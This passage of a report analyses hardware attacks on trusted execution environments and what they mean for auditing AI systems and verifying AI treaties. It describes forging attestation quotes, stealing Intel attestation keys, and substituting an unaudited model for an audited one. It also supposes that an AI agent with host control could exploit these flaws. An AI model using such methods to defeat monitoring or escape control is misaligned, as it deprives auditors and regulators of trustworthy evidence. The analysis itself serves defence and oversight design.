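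In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, which extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 memory and therefore to Intel TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Earlier work had put the cost of observing a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000, mostly with second-hand equipment, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

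The most serious result was on Intel hardware, where Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key that signs a machine's attestation key. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign arbitrary SGX or TDX quotes on any computer.

The machine was also up to date, with the status "UpToDate" in Intel's attestation system. A verifier that checked the certificate chain, looked for revocations and required recent firmware would have found nothing wrong with the forged quotes.

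Chuang and colleagues then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work without any TEE protection. They could now forge the quote of the confidential virtual machine that the GPU's report depends on, so they didn't have to break the GPU or steal NVIDIA's keys. An AI company could use the same method to present evidence for an audited model while serving customers a different one on unprotected GPUs.

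The demonstration on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone watching the memory connection. The keys belonged to a program and not to AMD's attestation system, so the TEE was compromised but its quote was still genuine. An attacker could still forge refund records this way, because the recorder's signing key also belongs to a program.

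Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which all the machines that check transactions share one master key inside SGX enclaves. Their attack on one machine exposed the key for the whole network. A retailer's key broker can limit such damage by giving each server its own signing key, so that a retailer who attacks one server can't sign records for all of them.

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, interferes with DDR5 memory instead of reading it. Their device stops selected writes from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, and one brief visit to install the device. Everything after the visit happens in software. DDRop works at full speed, whereas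 earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to gain access to memory that TDX should have protected. They demonstrated two consequences:

- They started a virtual machine of their own, replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one, and got a valid report from Intel's TDX module.
- They switched another party's virtual machine into a debugging mode, read its memory unencrypted, and then restored the original settings. The victim's attestation status didn't change.

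After Battering RAM, Intel had recommended a stronger memory setting called cryptographic integrity, available on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this setting prevents the second attack but not the first. It stops tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys, but an attacker who forges the measurement of its own virtual machine uses only its own key. This might be acceptable to a cloud customer, whose machine the setting protects from others, but not to the auditor, because the retailer owns the virtual machine that the auditor is checking.

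DDRop has more limited effects on AMD processors than on Intel's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the device can interfere with protected virtual machines on both companies' processors, but they report forging attestation only for Intel's TDX.

### Attacks that require only control of the host

TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that requires control of only the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that prepares the machine to start. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so this is a more direct failure of the design than an attack that needs further access.

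SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who may use each page of memory. AMD's security processor is supposed to set up this table before any confidential virtual machine starts. Fabricked keeps the setup from taking effect, although the security processor reports success. The hypervisor can then change protected memory, including where the chip stores a virtual machine's measurement.

The researchers started an altered virtual machine and made its report match the original's, which worked every time. In a separate attack, they let a virtual machine pass genuine attestation and then switched it into debugging mode. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 ms, and the virtual machine couldn't detect the failed attempts. Fabricked can therefore forge a measurement or compromise a TEE after it has produced an accurate quote. Schlüter and colleagues worked on their own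 server and didn't test commercial clouds, partly because a mistake could have disabled a provider's machine.

AMD has patched the flaw, CVE-2025-54510. Its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products" but lists firmware updates for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server lines. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* infers from this that Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors are probably exposed too. An auditor should require the update on all four lines. AMD also gives the minimum firmware value that a verifier should require for each.

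Fixing one fault may leave related ones open. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another software-only attack on the same internal connections in AMD processors. The attack again lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacks a running confidential virtual machine. The attacker controls the hypervisor, and the processor must have simultaneous multithreading (SMT) on, so that two threads share one core. Through an undocumented setting on one thread, the attacker can shift the stack pointer of the virtual machine on the other. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue from after finishing a task.

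Zhang and colleagues never read the virtual machine's memory directly. By shifting the pointer at chosen moments, they nevertheless

- recovered a private key from one faulty signature,
- got past a remote login's password check,
- got past the password check for administrator rights, and
- ran their own code in the kernel.

A method that can turn a failed password check into a pass could plausibly turn a policy engine's "deny" into "allow", although it was not tested on one. The start-up measurement would still be correct.

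AMD tracks StackWarp as CVE-2025-29943. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the same four EPYC lines as affected, along with several embedded versions, and the older 7001 and 7002 lines as unaffected. However, a table by Zhang and colleagues marks at least one 7002 processor as exploitable. AMD released processor microcode updates in July 2025, six months before the public announcement. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning SMT off on machines without the update.

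AMD rates StackWarp at 4.6 out of 10 for severity and Fabricked at 5.9. Both scores reflect the fact that the attacker must already have administrator rights, which are hard to get on an ordinary server. But the retailer starts with those rights, so the auditor should treat both flaws as more serious than their scores suggest.

The table compares the six attacks.

| Attack | Access | Result | Remedy |
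|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical, DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation keys | Physical security |
| Battering RAM | Brief physical, DDR4 | Access to SGX memory, compromised AMD SEV-SNP | Physical security, stronger integrity setting on newer Intel chips |
| TEE.fail | Physical and host, DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, program keys on AMD | Location checks, lists of approved chips |
| DDRop | Brief physical and host, DDR5 | Forged TDX measurements, access to other TDX machines, narrower effects on AMD | Physical security, with only partial help from Intel's integrity setting |
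| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Forged SEV-SNP measurements, access to protected memory | AMD firmware update |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Control of a running SEV-SNP machine | AMD update, or SMT off |

### Whose threat model?

Intel and AMD say the interposer attacks are outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product is meant to resist. Intel acknowledges that its server memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access, and it didn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. According to SC Media, both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

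The companies had set this limit before the attacks. Intel points to its 2021 paper, and AMD to its technical description of SEV-SNP. AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside the limit. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces updates against a physical attack on AMD's security processor, as an extra layer of defence.

The position is reasonable for many cloud customers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine may worry that a cloud administrator will copy its files, but still trust the provider to lock its buildings and watch its technicians. For that hospital, Fabricked and StackWarp are serious risks until the provider installs the updates, and TEE.fail is a smaller one.

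The limit matters even for a cloud customer because, as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider too. They say an interposer could get into a data centre through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels access. A customer who accepts the vendors' position therefore still has to trust the security of the provider's premises, even without trusting its software.

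How well the position holds up for governance proofs depends on which adversary the auditor has in mind:

- An intruder who reaches the retailer's server over a network can't install an interposer. The exclusion of physical attacks costs the auditor little here, unless somebody planted a device earlier. But an intruder who takes over the hypervisor could use StackWarp on an unpatched server, and one who can also replace the motherboard firmware could use Fabricked.
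- The AI agent is in much the same position as the intruder if it gains administrator control of the host. Patches and a separate host for the agent are sensible defences against it.
- The retailer, as operator, can open the machine, install a device, control the hypervisor and choose when to update. The vendors exclude exactly the access that the retailer has.

TEE manufacturers expect the operator to provide physical security, but a regulator can't rely on that when the operator is the suspect. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Many of these networks let anyone's machine join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation quote.

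The auditor is better off if the retailer rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, because the provider then controls the building, the hypervisor and the firmware. Most of these attacks would need help from the provider or a corrupt employee, and the provider has much less interest in hiding a $900 refund than the retailer does.

### Weighing the remedies

Patches work best against the software attacks, provided the verifier requires them. If an auditor accepts any genuine AMD quote, the retailer can keep old firmware and use Fabricked on it. AMD also publishes minimum values for StackWarp, but not for the 8004 line, so an auditor checking one of those machines may need other evidence that the update is installed.

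Updating the firmware also doesn't show that earlier records are trustworthy. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, AMD released the server firmware in late November and December, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2026. A refund record from October 2025 may carry a valid signature from an affected machine, but the auditor can't establish afterward that nobody used the flaw. A digest that the auditor received that October wouldn't establish this either, because it rules out only later changes.

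Schlüter and colleagues also describe a problem with responsible disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Cloud providers need early notice so that they can install the patches, but in confidential computing they may also be the attackers. An operator that gets early notice learns how to cheat before its auditor knows about the flaw.

No such patch is available for the memory encryption itself. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't change the encryption engine in current processors with a microcode update. They expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

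When a key is stolen, the manufacturer usually revokes its certificate, and a verifier that checks revocations will then reject further quotes that depend on it. This helps when an honest company reports a theft. A retailer that stole the key from its own server wouldn't report it, and its forged quotes would look the same as genuine ones. The auditor might notice if the retailer used one key for more machines than it should, but a careful retailer would avoid that.

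If somebody exposes the theft, the auditor should treat old quotes like records signed with a revoked key and rely only on those that an outside witness received before the theft. If the date of the theft is unknown, even the witnessed quotes become doubtful.

Revocation works poorly against forged measurements. The manufacturer could block a chip found to have been used in a DDRop attack, but the operator could move the attack device to another server. Blocking every affected processor model would stop the forgeries but also disable honest users' machines.

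Physical custody addresses the cause more directly. The governed machine could be kept in a data centre that the auditor trusts, with staff from two organisations present whenever anyone opens the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of TEE networks now verify that machines are in a secure cloud, and that others are adopting lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold.

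As with *TEE Anchor*'s proposal, naming the owner doesn't help the auditor if the owner is the retailer. Lists of processors can also go out of date when a company moves or sells a machine. Because someone could plant a device during manufacture or delivery, custody has to start before the machine reaches the data centre. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker elsewhere can sign quotes as if they came from a machine that never moved, so the keys must also have been safe before the machine went on the list.

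Tamper detection is meant to reveal that somebody has opened the machine, rather than prevent it. Numbered seals, cameras and switches that erase keys when the case opens can all help. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that a person can install DDRop in minutes, so an annual inspection of unsealed machines would provide little assurance. Server memory also fails in normal use, which gives the retailer a legitimate reason to break a seal. The auditor would need to require that somebody independent attend each repair and that keys be replaced after any unexplained opening.

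Stronger memory protection would remove the weakness that the interposers exploit. The processor could check memory against a Merkle tree whose root it stores internally, so that an old value would no longer match. This adds work to each memory access, and the extra work grows with the amount of memory protected. Encryption that produces a new ciphertext on every write, even for the same data, would also prevent the dictionary method behind TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say that combining these protections with the memory sizes that servers need requires further research. Companies would then have to replace their existing processors.

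Until such hardware exists, the best arrangement is probably to run the refund agent on a rented machine in a trusted provider's building, with current firmware, a separate signing key for each server, and SMT turned off until the StackWarp patch is installed. The auditor would still need the payment provider's own list of payments, because a forged quote can't remove $900 from it.

### Verification against states

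A government checking another government's compliance with an AI treaty may be unable to send inspectors, demand bank records or impose fines, as a regulator investigating a retailer can. The government being checked can own the data centres, compel technicians to cooperate and intercept hardware in transit, and it can easily afford a $159 device.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. The mechanisms monitor what AI chips do, verify claims about their use, or restrict that use. Ansari finds that those most necessary for treaties are the least mature. They include counters that measure a chip's computation, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware.

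Commercial attestation lets a cloud customer check whether a particular machine loaded particular software, but a treaty inspector might need to know how much computation a country used to train its largest model, and whether it has undeclared chips. Even perfect quotes from the declared machines wouldn't reveal a secret data centre.

Existing regulation doesn't yet solve even the easier domestic problem. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. But Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' own figures and had not set up an independent technical way to check them.

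Some evidence from outside the chip is available now. Cloud providers' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Power meters can reveal a large computing site, and infrared images may reveal an undeclared one. These sources don't require trusting the chip, but they are imprecise. Electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

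A counter inside the chip would be more precise. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the performance counters in existing chips | Lowest cost | Firmware can reach the counters, which engineers built for debugging |
| Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip | No single block to defeat, and less than 1% of an H100's area | Each block is physically exposed |
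| Put one supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and an enclosed processor where more assurance is needed. The recent attacks support this caution about existing counters. Fabricked shows that a security feature can fail when it depends on settings that the operator's firmware can access, and an operator under a treaty might control all the firmware.

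For treaty hardware, Ansari proposes a standard of tamper evidence like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. An attack should leave signs that an inspector can find, even if the equipment can't resist every attack. Commercial TEEs don't meet this standard by themselves. TEE.fail stole a key from a machine that still had its trusted status, and DDRop produced valid reports with false measurements. For now, signs of tampering would have to come from outside the chip, through seals, cameras, inspections and power readings.

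Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough. If they started in late 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that this period may not last much longer than the work would take.
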